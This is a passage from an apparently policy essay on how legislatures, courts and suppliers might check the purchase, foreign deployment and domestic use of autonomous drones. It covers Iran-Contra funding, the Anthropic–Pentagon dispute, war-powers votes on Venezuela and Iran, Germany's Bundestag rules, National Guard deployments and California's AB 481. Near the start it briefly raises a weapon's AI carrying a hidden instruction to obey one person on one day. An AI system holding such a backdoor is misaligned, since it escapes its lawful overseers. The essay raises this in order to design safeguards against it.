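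Under Senator Gillibrand's bill, some of this checking would happen before the contract award, because the department couldn't buy an autonomous weapon without the secretary's certificate, so sellers would have a strong reason to cooperate. But the secretary also wants the weapon, and the president can fire the secretary. An outside testing body would be more independent, though it would need secret data, skilled staff and protection from companies with billions of dollars at stake. Emergency purchasing rules could still let the department buy without waiting.

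A certificate would also have to cover hidden instructions. Tests can show that a drone hits ships and avoids fishing boats, but they are much less likely to reveal a hidden instruction to obey one person on one particular day. Inspectors would need to see how the company trained the system and who could change it, as well as its test results.

### Money from outside the budget

A government that can't get money from its legislature may look elsewhere. From October 1984 the Boland Amendment, a US law, barred the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies involved in intelligence from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. National Security Council staff kept them supplied anyway. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, private Americans also donated, and about $3.8 million came from secret missile sales to Iran.

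The arrangement lasted about two years. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and captured a crew member, and a month later a Lebanese magazine revealed the sales to Iran. The weapons had reached the Contras long before Congress held hearings and prosecutors won several convictions. Courts overturned some of those convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned other participants.

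A factory that makes 4,000 coastal drones would be harder to hide than a few planes full of rifles. But cheap drones make the difference smaller, because $32 million would buy about 11,000 of them at $2,900 each. Some gifts also wouldn't have to be secret. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the Pentagon openly accepted $130 million from a private donor toward soldiers' pay.

The executive can also move money that Congress approved for other purposes. In 2019 Congress provided about $1.4 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than President Trump wanted. His administration then took about $6 billion from military accounts, partly under an emergency declaration, and the Supreme Court let some of the disputed spending continue during the lawsuits. To prevent such workarounds, a law would have to prohibit any agency from making the purchase with money from any source,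 including gifts and transfers. The Boland law named particular agencies, and officials argued that it did not apply to the National Security Council.

### Can a supplier refuse?

A company can refuse to sell or set conditions on a sale, so suppliers could serve as approvers. Unlike an under secretary, the head of a private company doesn't work for the president. In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep conditions on its sales.

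US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

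In February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told its representatives that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which allows the department to exclude it from sensitive contracts, and barred all military contractors from doing business with it.

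America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the department's basic argument, that decisions about war should remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or condition an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael also pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the department's terms. He said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. If he is right, commanders could have had to wait for a company's permission during an operation.

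Anthropic argued that it knew the limits of its own product. Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law doesn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another vendor. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

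Both arguments have some merit. The president answers to voters and Amodei does not, so a company veto over ordinary military operations would be hard to defend. But a usurper tries to escape that accountability, and "all lawful uses" gives little protection if the usurper also controls the government's lawyers. A legislature could write the two restrictions into law, which would answer the complaint that unelected executives had imposed them.

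The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two statutes. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and misapplied a law about sabotage by "an adversary". She noted that Hegseth had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and that a day after the formal designation Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

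On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under another statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that the statute doesn't require a bad motive. It considered Anthropic to have manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery, but the court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

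The exclusion therefore still applied to Defense Department work in late November, though not across the whole government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive.

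Even a complete victory for Anthropic would give suppliers only a weak veto. Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever vendor it likes. If four companies can supply similar software, the department needs only one of them to agree, whereas a law requiring agreement from both a court and a legislature would let either one stop the purchase. A supplier has that power only if nobody else can make the product, and then the public has to worry about what else the company might do with its power.

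A supplier may also be unable to tell whether the buyer keeps its promises. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were only contractual, and the company couldn't see the department's prompts or shut the model down. A technical lock would be stronger, but under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning a company that adds one without the government's consent may risk exclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. A legislature that wants locks would do better to require them by law than leave them to suppliers.

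Suppliers can still win some conditions when the government badly wants their product. The White House chief of staff reportedly overruled the Pentagon on Anthropic's contract with the National Security Agency, which collects foreign electronic intelligence. The revised contract dropped the "any lawful use" language and restricted how Anthropic's tools could be used on data about American citizens, according to The Cipher Brief. But the White House made that concession during ordinary bargaining. A president seizing power could ignore the clause, and Anthropic might not find out.

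## What can a veto on sending a system abroad stop?

After the coastal drones pass the fielding review and enter service, the president may want to send them abroad. Suppose the navy loads 400 of them onto a ship bound for a foreign strait, where they are to attack another country's patrol boats. An American president can send the ship first and argue with Congress afterward, while a German government would normally have to win a vote in parliament before the ship sailed.

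A veto over foreign missions can't directly stop a coup, because coups happen at home. But a war gives a leader more money, more secrecy and more reasons to switch weapons on. Both countries have also had their rules for decades, long enough for us to see how they work when a leader would rather not ask for approval.

### Report first, vote later

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over Richard Nixon's veto. Its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before introducing armed forces into hostilities. The president must also report in writing within 48 hours of putting forces into hostilities, moving combat-equipped forces into a foreign country, or substantially enlarging a combat force already there. The 400 drones could sink the patrol boats before that report is due.

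Neither duty gives Congress a veto, so the law adds two ways to end an operation. If Congress hasn't authorized the hostilities within 60 days, the president must stop them, with up to 30 more days to withdraw troops safely. In effect, the operation needs Congress's positive approval to continue after 60 days. Congress can also order the forces out at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president doesn't sign. This was meant to make it easy for Congress to end an operation, since simple majorities would be enough.

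A Supreme Court case about a student visa undermined Congress's power to end a war by concurrent resolution. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. A statute allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such decisions, and in December 1975 the House canceled this one without debate or a recorded vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court held that the House had in effect legislated, which requires passage by both chambers and presentation to the president. The same rule keeps a committee from vetoing contracts. A concurrent resolution to end a war seems to break it too, because the resolution never reaches the president.

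*What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) calls this the conventional view, though no court has ruled on it. The legal scholar Michael Glennon disagrees, according to The Nation (2026). He argues that in Chadha's case Congress had delegated a power and then wanted to take it back, whereas the War Powers Resolution delegates nothing. Glennon may be right, but presidents of both parties have rejected the resolution's provision, and a president who wants to keep fighting needs only a plausible legal excuse.

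Congress responded in 1983 by creating a fast-track procedure for joint resolutions in the Senate, but not in the House. A joint resolution has the force of law, but the president can veto it. As described earlier, 34 senators could then sustain the veto and keep the drones in the strait, even if the other 501 members of Congress wanted them back.

If every member votes, opponents of a mission need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a presidential veto. If the mission instead needed Congress's approval, 218 representatives could block it without support from any senators.

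### Germany's vote before the mission

In 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the Bundestag must consent before the government sends armed forces on missions abroad. The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 sets out the procedure, with an exception for imminent danger. In its request, the government must state the mission's task, area, legal basis, duration and cost, the maximum number of soldiers, and the capabilities they will bring. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it.

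Mandates usually last no more than a year, so the government must seek renewal to continue a deployment. The Bundestag can also end a deployment early by withdrawing its consent, which takes a simple majority. A mandate for the strait might allow one ship and 150 soldiers to protect merchant vessels for six months. If the government then wanted to attack patrol boats in their home port, it would need a new vote.

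As far as is known, the Bundestag has never refused a government's request to send troops abroad. That could mean the veto is a formality, or that ministers don't request missions they expect it to reject. It came closest to refusing in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to send up to 3,900 troops to join the US-led campaign against terrorism. Some members of his coalition objected, so he tied the decision to a vote of confidence. He won by 336 votes to 326, and had needed 334.

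There is better evidence that the need for consent shapes missions. Mandates for Afghanistan capped the number of German troops, at 5,350 in 2010, and kept most of them in Kabul and the north. When the government wanted to add Tornado reconnaissance jets in 2007, it sought a separate mandate for the planes and up to 500 more troops. Ministers had their own reasons for caution, so the need for consent doesn't explain every limit. Still, the Tornado vote is a useful precedent for drones, because the Bundestag debated the new equipment separately even though German troops were already in the country.

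The government has also tried to do without a vote. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, German crews flew over Turkey in NATO radar planes, and the government described the flights as routine. In 2008 the constitutional court ruled that the flights had needed parliament's consent, although the planes were unarmed, because there were concrete signs that the crews might be drawn into the war. The ruling came too late to affect that mission, but it bound later governments.

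A chancellor with a loyal majority could still get consent for almost anything, and the budget committee's votes on contracts have the same weakness. An American president more often faces a hostile legislature, so requiring positive approval would be a stronger check in the United States. It would also block more missions that the country might need.

### Venezuela and Iran

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Five days later the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a resolution that would have required Congress to approve any further force there. Five Republicans supported it, and Trump vowed to end their careers. According to *Senate GOP shields Trump from limits to his war powers in Venezuela* (Rimmer, Barrett and Raju, 2026), two of them, Josh Hawley and Todd Young, changed sides. On January 14 the Senate dismissed the resolution by 51 votes to 50,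 with the tie broken by Vice President JD Vance, a member of the administration it would have restrained. A House resolution failed on January 22 in a 215–215 tie.

Young said the administration had promised to seek approval before "any major military operation in Venezuela". The threat of a vote therefore won only a promise, and the president would decide what counted as major. The votes also came after the raid was over, as often happens. *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, uses data from New York University to show that of nearly 40 operations that presidents reported as rescues or responses to threats, 30 ended within two days, before the report to Congress was due.

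The war in Iran lasted long enough to test the rest of the law. It began with US and Israeli strikes on February 28, and opponents in Congress lost the early votes mostly along party lines. The House vote on March 5 was only on whether to consider a resolution, as the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) explains. On April 15 the Senate rejected its fourth resolution, as counted by NIAC (2026), an advocacy group for Iranian Americans. CBS News' *Latest effort to rein in Trump on Iran falls short* reports that some Republicans hinted they might change their votes once the 60 days ran out on May 1.

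A ceasefire had begun on April 7, and at the deadline Trump declared that it had "terminated" hostilities (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that the US blockade continued. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, joined the opponents in the Senate's first vote after the deadline, but they lost by one vote (States Newsroom, 2026).

On June 23 the Senate adopted *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026), which the House had already passed. It directed the president to remove US forces from hostilities against Iran, except those needed to defend against imminent attack. It was the first such concurrent resolution to pass both chambers. Trump refused to comply and criticized the Republicans who had supported it. A day later one of them, Bill Cassidy, helped block a separate resolution, according to ABC News' *In reversal, Senate votes to block war powers resolution* (2026).

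In July the ceasefire collapsed. *House rebukes Trump in vote to restrict his Iran war powers* (Kim, Main and Rimmer, 2026) describes the votes that followed. The administration notified Congress that "military action" had restarted and treated it as a new conflict with a new 60-day clock. That period also ran out, and the war continued (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*). By November Hawley was arguing that the operation didn't meet the legal definition of hostilities (Hindustan Times, *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations*, 2026).

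The table gives the votes on Iran, with those in favor of restraining the president first.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Count | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | Senate | 47–53 on April 15 | Six attempts, all failed | NIAC; States Newsroom |
| March 5 | House | 212–219 | Failed | Council on Foreign Relations |
| April 16 | House | 213–214 | Failed | CBS News |
| May 13 | Senate | 49–50 | Failed | States Newsroom |
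| May 14 | House | 212–212 | Failed on a tie | The Jerusalem Post |
| May 19 | Senate | 50–47 | Moved out of committee | Anderson |
| June 3 | House | 215–208 | Passed | Anderson |
| June 23 | Senate | Narrow majority | Completed the June 3 resolution | ABC News |
| June 24 | Senate | 47–50 | Failed | ABC News |
| July 23 | House | 214–208 | Passed | Kim and colleagues |
| July 23 | Senate | 47–49 | Failed | Kim and colleagues |
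| September 15 | House | 220–204 | Passed | Hindustan Times |
| September 24 | Senate | 49–50 | Rejected the House's July resolution | CBS News |
| November 19 | Senate | 48–51 | Rejected the House's September resolution | Hindustan Times |

Even at their strongest in the House, on September 15, opponents were 63 votes short of the 283 needed for two-thirds of those voting. In the Senate on September 24, they were 17 short of the 66 needed. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. With full attendance and no defections, they would still need 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives to override a veto.

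Under positive approval, the September majority in the House could have denied the president authority for the war without the Senate. But this requirement can be evaded. The 60-day clock already requires positive approval after a delay, and the administration avoided the clock by claiming that hostilities had ended and later that new ones had begun. Just Security calls this "salami-slicing" and notes that administrations of both parties have done it. A government could also evade a German-style rule if it alone decided what counts as an armed mission.

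The failed and ignored votes may still matter in court. American judges usually avoid disputes over war powers, but Anderson argues that a resolution from both chambers makes it harder for the president to claim that Congress has acquiesced, and may make judges more willing to hear a case. After the July vote, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he would propose suing the administration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Opponents have also sought an amendment to stop spending on offensive operations in Iran, though Senator Peter Welch warned that the president could get round this by moving money within the Pentagon.

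Republican leaders objected to the votes on practical grounds, with House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that a resolution would weaken the president's position in peace talks (DeChalus, Ferris and Kim (2026), in *House votes to limit Trump’s Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke*). He had a point, since an enemy that sees Congress nearly end a war every few weeks has a reason to put off a deal. A vote before the war would avoid some of this problem, because the president would start the war only with Congress's support.

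### Does a drone count as armed forces?

In March 2011 President Barack Obama ordered air strikes on Libya, and the 60 days ran out in May. In June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the operation no longer amounted to "hostilities". He argued that NATO had taken over a limited mission to protect civilians, the United States had no ground troops there, Libyan forces had little chance of hurting Americans, and the conflict seemed unlikely to escalate. The United States mostly supplied fuel and intelligence to its allies, but its planes and armed drones still attacked some targets.

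Koh's argument depended on all these limits together, and he did not claim that drone strikes could never be hostilities. The argument had some basis in the law's purpose, since Congress had wanted to prevent another long commitment of American soldiers like Vietnam. But the House committee that worked on the 1973 law said it chose "hostilities" because the word was broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation before anyone fired. The Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reportedly disagreed with Koh, but Obama sided with him.

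On June 24 the House refused to authorize the Libya operation, by 295 votes to 123, and then refused to restrict its funding, by 238 to 180. Many members didn't want to be responsible for the war or for ending it. Their indecision let the operation continue until October because stopping it required a vote. If continuing had required approval, the same votes would have ended it.

The Trump administration made a simpler argument in 2025, during its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. An official told reporters that the strikes weren't hostilities because they came largely from drones launched by navy ships, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans. If this argument holds, the law will apply less and less as machines replace soldiers. For example, the 400 drones in the strait could destroy a navy without putting any American sailors in range.

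A government lawyer could go further and argue that sending a drone doesn't count as introducing armed forces at all. One clause of the law extends "introduction" of the armed forces to the "assignment of members of such armed forces" to accompany foreign troops in combat (U.S. Code), and members are people. The better reading is probably that a navy drone belongs to the armed forces just as a navy ship does. But in January Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that there were "no U.S. Armed Forces in Venezuela", and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used his letter to argue that the law didn't apply (The American Conservative's *Senate Blocks War Powers Resolution on Venezuela*). If drones were based offshore, a president could make the same claim during a bombing campaign.

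German law has a similar gap. The 2005 act requires consent when soldiers are involved in an armed operation or are likely to be, and each mandate caps the number of soldiers. The ruling on the radar planes would probably cover soldiers who supervise drones from a distant base. It is less clear how the act would treat drones that run without soldiers supervising them. A cap of 150 soldiers also does little to limit the size of a force in which each soldier supervises 100 machines.

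A clause that names autonomous systems would therefore have to define hostilities by what the weapons do to people and property abroad, regardless of the danger to the country's own troops. It would also have to cover the navy's systems, those owned by contractors, and the software that picks their targets. A cap on the numbers sent abroad should count machines as well as soldiers and, like a limit on purchases, account for what the machines can do.

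"Sending" is just as hard to define. A government can upload attack software to a surveillance drone already in the region, or activate armed drones stored in a foreign warehouse, without moving a drone across a border. The clause should treat both as new deployments, along with launches from international waters and transfers to an ally that will use the drones on the government's behalf. Otherwise the president could get consent for a harmless mission and later change it without asking again.

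The clause also needs a rule for when a mission ends. *H. Con. Res. 86* directed the president to "remove" forces, but a drone that can fly back in two hours has not really been removed. Legislators could require the armed forces to disable the weapons and let outside inspectors check. To stop a government from splitting one operation into several short ones, renewed attacks on the same enemy within, say, a year could count as the same operation, so that a ceasefire would pause the time limit without resetting it.

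Without a penalty, the president could ignore these definitions as easily as the June resolution. Two reform bills that Just Security supports would automatically cut off money for unauthorized offensive operations, so Congress wouldn't need to vote again. They would also shorten the limit for defensive operations from 60 days to 20. Both changes would help in a long war, but a cutoff, like a refusal to pay for spare parts, would come too late to stop a short one.

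Someone outside the government also has to decide whether the clause applies. In Germany, a parliamentary group can take that dispute to the constitutional court, as one did over the radar planes. The House version of the reform would make it easier for American judges to rule on such cases, but the Senate version has no such provision. Even a court willing to rule would have to do so within days to affect the patrol boat crews.

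## What can a veto on using a system at home stop?

Legislators wrote the rules on foreign missions with wars in mind, so those rules are little help when the president sends the 400 coastal drones to the capital. That order is more useful to a usurper than one sending the drones to a distant strait, because someone seizing power has to control the parliament, the main courts and the streets around them.

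A change of role is also harder to detect than a purchase. Building 4,000 drones takes a factory and years of payments, but giving 400 of them a new role may take one order and a change of settings. From a depot 150 kilometers away, drones flying at 100 kilometers an hour would reach the capital in 90 minutes. Armed forces move equipment for repairs and exercises all the time, so a convoy on the highway wouldn't prove that the drones' role had changed, and drones that already guard the capital's harbor wouldn't have to move at all.

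A similar change has happened in Washington, with soldiers instead of drones. Members of the National Guard, part-time soldiers who usually serve under state governors, have patrolled the city since August 2025. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Ramps Up Military Force in Trump's 'Safe' D.C* relays a Politico report that a Pentagon memo of October 29, 2026 gave the troops Humvees, boats and dozens of marked police cars, and let them support drug raids, though they still may not chase suspects or make arrests. Neither Congress nor the city had to approve the new tasks.

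### What American law allows

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison. The act applies to "any part" of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force, so it probably covers a navy drone. A related law requires the defense secretary to prevent direct participation by "a member" of the armed forces in searches, seizures and arrests. That wording is narrower, because a drone isn't a member.

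The act is a prohibition, not a veto, because nobody has to agree before the troops move. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to bring any prosecution, and as far as anyone knows it has never won a conviction under the act. In 2024 the Supreme Court also gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts. The threat of prison therefore falls mainly on the officers who would carry out an unlawful order, and with automation fewer of those officers are needed.

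The act also doesn't cover civilian agencies or Guard troops under a governor's command. A president who transferred the 400 drones to the border patrol could argue that they were no longer part of the navy.

The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress began passing in the 1790s. One provision applies when a state asks for help against an insurrection, and the other two need no request. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* quotes the second provision, which lets the president use troops "whenever the President considers" that unlawful obstructions or rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must first order the crowd to disperse, but doesn't need consent from Congress or a judge, and the act sets no time limit. In an 1827 case about the militia, the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether such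 an emergency exists.

A president who wants 400 drones in the capital could therefore decide whether the crowd justifies them. But there was a good reason to give presidents this power. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of a federal court. President Dwight Eisenhower invoked the Insurrection Act, took command of the Arkansas Guard and sent about 1,000 paratroopers to escort the students in. If Eisenhower had needed the governor's consent, the governor could have kept the students out.

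A third law, from 1908, lets the president put a state's Guard under federal command ("federalize" it) in an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Presidents had rarely used it before 2025.

### How long the troops stayed

On June 7, 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, President Trump used the 1908 law to take over part of California's Guard against the governor's wishes. He sent about 4,000 Guard troops and 700 Marines. California sued two days later, and a federal judge ruled against the deployment on June 12. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the judge's order the same day and later said judges must give the president great deference on such decisions.

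The administration extended the deployment several times and kept about 100 troops in the city until December, according to GBH (2025). On October 23, 2026, more than 16 months after the original order, the same three appeals judges ruled two to one that the takeover had been unlawful. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that one of Trump's appointees joined the majority.

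In Chicago, Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard on October 4, 2025, and troops from Texas followed a day later. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) reports that a judge blocked the deployment on October 9 and that the order stayed in force. The appeals court for Illinois let the government keep the troops under federal command but not deploy them.

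| City | President's order | First ruling against it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | June 7, 2025 | June 12 (5 days later) | Appeals court suspended the ruling; troops stayed until December |
| Washington | August 11, 2025 | November 20 (101 days later) | Appeals court suspended the ruling; nearly 3,000 troops remained in October 2026 |
| Portland, Oregon | September 27, 2025 | October 4 (7 days later) | Further litigation; troops mostly waited on standby |
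| Chicago | October 4, 2025 | October 9 (5 days later) | Ruling held; troops stayed off the streets |

The judges in Los Angeles and Chicago ruled equally fast, so the outcome depended on whether the troops were deployed during the appeal. They stayed on the streets in Los Angeles but in their barracks in Chicago. A law on domestic drones could settle this in advance by requiring the drones to stay in their depots until the last appeal ends.

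Even a ruling after five days would come too late to stop a coup that takes one night. The speed also depended on unusual preparation, and a usurper would probably give less warning. KIOS's *Behind the front lines of the legal battle against Trump's National Guard* (2026) describes how Democratic state attorneys general began preparing for these cases before the 2024 election, because Trump and his advisers had talked openly about using the military in cities.

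Judges also rely on facts the government gives them. The Los Angeles Times reports that an appeals panel in the Portland case sided with the administration partly because of figures the Justice Department later admitted were false. An approver who has to decide within hours whether a crowd is violent would be even less likely to catch such an error, and so would need independent sources of information.

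### What the Supreme Court decided

In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the president on December 23, 80 days after his National Guard order for Chicago. Five justices reasoned that "regular forces" in the 1908 law probably means the professional military, not civilian agents. On that reading, a president can call up the Guard only if he could not enforce the law even with the military. That test makes sense only where the military could lawfully enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids that, and the government had not identified an exception.

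The ruling was preliminary, and the Court didn't decide how far judges may review a president's factual claims. In January 2026 Trump withdrew the remaining federalized troops from California, Oregon and Illinois. The Ninth Circuit did review Trump's factual claims in its October ruling. It defined a rebellion as an armed and organized uprising against the government as a whole, and held that his claim of one in Los Angeles "did not reflect a colorable assessment within a range of honest judgment".

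Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result in Chicago but wanted a narrower ruling. He asked his colleagues to imagine a mob about to storm a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and regular troops too far away. He wrote that, under the majority's reading, the president presumably couldn't use the 1908 law to call out the Guard to protect the judges inside. He also thought the decision could lead presidents to use the regular military more often.

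That is a drawback of any strict rule, although the president would still have other options. Just Security describes two: the Insurrection Act and a claimed constitutional power to protect federal property and staff. It argues that the administration has made both harder to use. The administration's lawyers told the Court that guarding federal buildings isn't "executing the laws", which is the purpose the Insurrection Act names, and that regular soldiers are poorly suited to city streets. An ordinary administration could lose a lawsuit for contradicting its earlier arguments, but a usurper who expects to control the courts soon has little reason to worry about that.

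Trump has threatened to use the act more than once, including on January 15, 2026, over protests in Minneapolis. He backed away the next day, but on January 18 the Pentagon reportedly told 1,500 soldiers to prepare for a possible deployment there. Märkle (2026), in *Trump spielt vor den Midterms mit einem gefährlichen Brandbeschleuniger*, reports that Trump raised the idea again in early October, a month before the congressional elections.

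The capital needs protection from a coup more than any other city, but a president's legal power over troops is widest there because Washington has no governor and the president commands its Guard directly. In December 2025 an appeals panel suggested that the president may have "a unique power" to mobilize the Guard in the city. When the court heard the case in October 2026, the judges began by asking whether that power has any limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). By then the troops had been there 14 months, and the administration had extended their mission through January 2029.

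Requiring a local request wouldn't help much if the president's appointees or allies could make it. Under a Washington, D.C., law, either the mayor or the city's U.S. marshal, whom the president appoints, may ask the president to call out the Guard against a riot. Governors are more independent, though many belong to the president's party. Tennessee's Republican governor welcomed troops in Memphis in 2025 while local officials objected. A state judge blocked that deployment in November, but her ruling too had no effect while the state appealed.

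### Germany's stop vote

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is stricter. Apart from defending the country, the government may use the armed forces only where the constitution expressly permits it. Article 87a allows soldiers to help the police fight organized and militarily armed insurgents, but only if the danger threatens the existence or democratic order of the country or one of its states and the police are too weak to deal with it alone. The government must end the operation if either chamber of parliament demands it.

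The second chamber strengthens this check. A chancellor normally has a majority in the Bundestag, but the Bundesrat represents the 16 state governments, and opposition parties often run enough of them to affect its decisions. The Bundesrat can end the deployment with 35 of its 69 votes. The chancellor can't veto that decision, whereas an American president could veto a resolution ordering the drones out of the capital.

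Still, the German rule provides only for a vote to stop a deployment, so a chancellor could send the drones before either chamber meets. South Korea's parliament voted against martial law within hours in December 2024, but a better-prepared usurper might keep the members out of the building. As far as anyone knows, no German government has used soldiers under this clause, so how quickly the chambers would act is untested.

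The legal conditions for domestic use may be more useful than parliament's vote. People climbing over a barrier aren't militarily armed insurgents, so sending drones against them would be unlawful from the start, and a soldier or technician at the depot could see that without waiting for parliament. An American technician would find it much harder to tell, because the Insurrection Act leaves the judgment to the president.

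### The robot in Dallas

Police can also give a machine a dangerous new role. On July 7, 2016, a gunman in Dallas, Micah Johnson, killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of failed negotiations, the police chief, David Brown, asked his officers for a plan. They attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it toward Johnson and killed him. Brown later said they had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. It was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone.

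The robot wasn't autonomous, and many people thought the killing was justified, because Johnson had threatened to kill more officers. A grand jury declined to charge anyone. But the city had bought the robot to keep people away from bombs. A council with a purchase veto would almost certainly have approved it, and rightly. The police could still have tried to kill with the robot, even though the council's approval wouldn't have authorized that.

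Changing the robot's role was also very easy. The police needed no new software or robot, only explosives they already had. A rule based on counting weapons would not have included the robot until that night.

### California's approval of uses

California has since covered this gap with Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), passed in 2021. The law requires police and sheriff's departments to get approval from their local governing body, usually a city council or county board, before they acquire or use certain military equipment. The governing body must adopt a written policy on the equipment by ordinance. According to LCW, a California law firm, the policy must list each item's type, quantity, capabilities, purposes and authorized uses.

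In California, a department needs its governing body's approval to buy the equipment, and again before using it for a new purpose, in a new manner or through a person the body hasn't approved. Officers who wanted to put a bomb on a robot would therefore need a vote first, unless the department's policy already allowed it. The law also applies when a department works with another agency that brings its own equipment, so a city's police can't avoid the vote by borrowing a neighbor's drone.

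Under the law, San Francisco's police department soon had to submit a policy for robots it already owned. One supervisor proposed a sentence barring officers from using them as force against any person. The department replaced it with wording that allowed officers to kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and they had no better option. The Board of Supervisors approved the policy eight to three on November 29, 2022. The department said it had no plans to put guns on its robots but might equip them with explosives in extreme cases.

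Protests followed, and the board reversed itself on December 6. It banned the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. San Francisco ordinances need two votes on different days, so the public had a week to object before the policy became final. Without AB 481, the department might have decided the question internally, or it might not have come up until an emergency.

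The episode also shows how much a legislature may approve when the police describe a frightening enough case. Eight of 11 supervisors accepted the argument before the protests changed the outcome. Their choice was defensible, because a robot might end a siege without risking an officer's life. But if a council gives general permission for extreme cases, the police decide which cases are extreme.

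Departments have followed AB 481 unevenly. Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026), in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments. Only 23 of the 108 agencies, seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, had posted both a policy and a full set of annual reports since 2022. (A footnote lists nine sheriffs, but the memo elsewhere notes gaps in the records of two of them.) Six sheriffs and six police departments had posted no reports.

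For their reports, four departments posted inventories with no information about how officers had used the equipment during the year. In 15 counties the sheriff had a general policy but lacked the separate rules for each type of equipment that would prevent officers from using it in a new role. The authors work for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group that campaigns for tighter limits on police weapons, but they name the agencies, so anyone can check most of their findings.

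A missing web page makes a breach harder to spot, because a council that never learns what its police did with a drone last year can't tell whether this year's use is new. The missing page doesn't prove that a council failed to approve something or that officers used a robot unlawfully.

The definition of military equipment may also be out of date. Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *AB 481* defines drones and robots as "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles". A drone that chooses its own route and targets isn't obviously remotely piloted, so a department could argue that the most autonomous machines need no approval. California changed the definition in September 2024, according to LAPD's *Assembly Bill 481*, and legislators could change it again.

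### A separate vote for domestic roles

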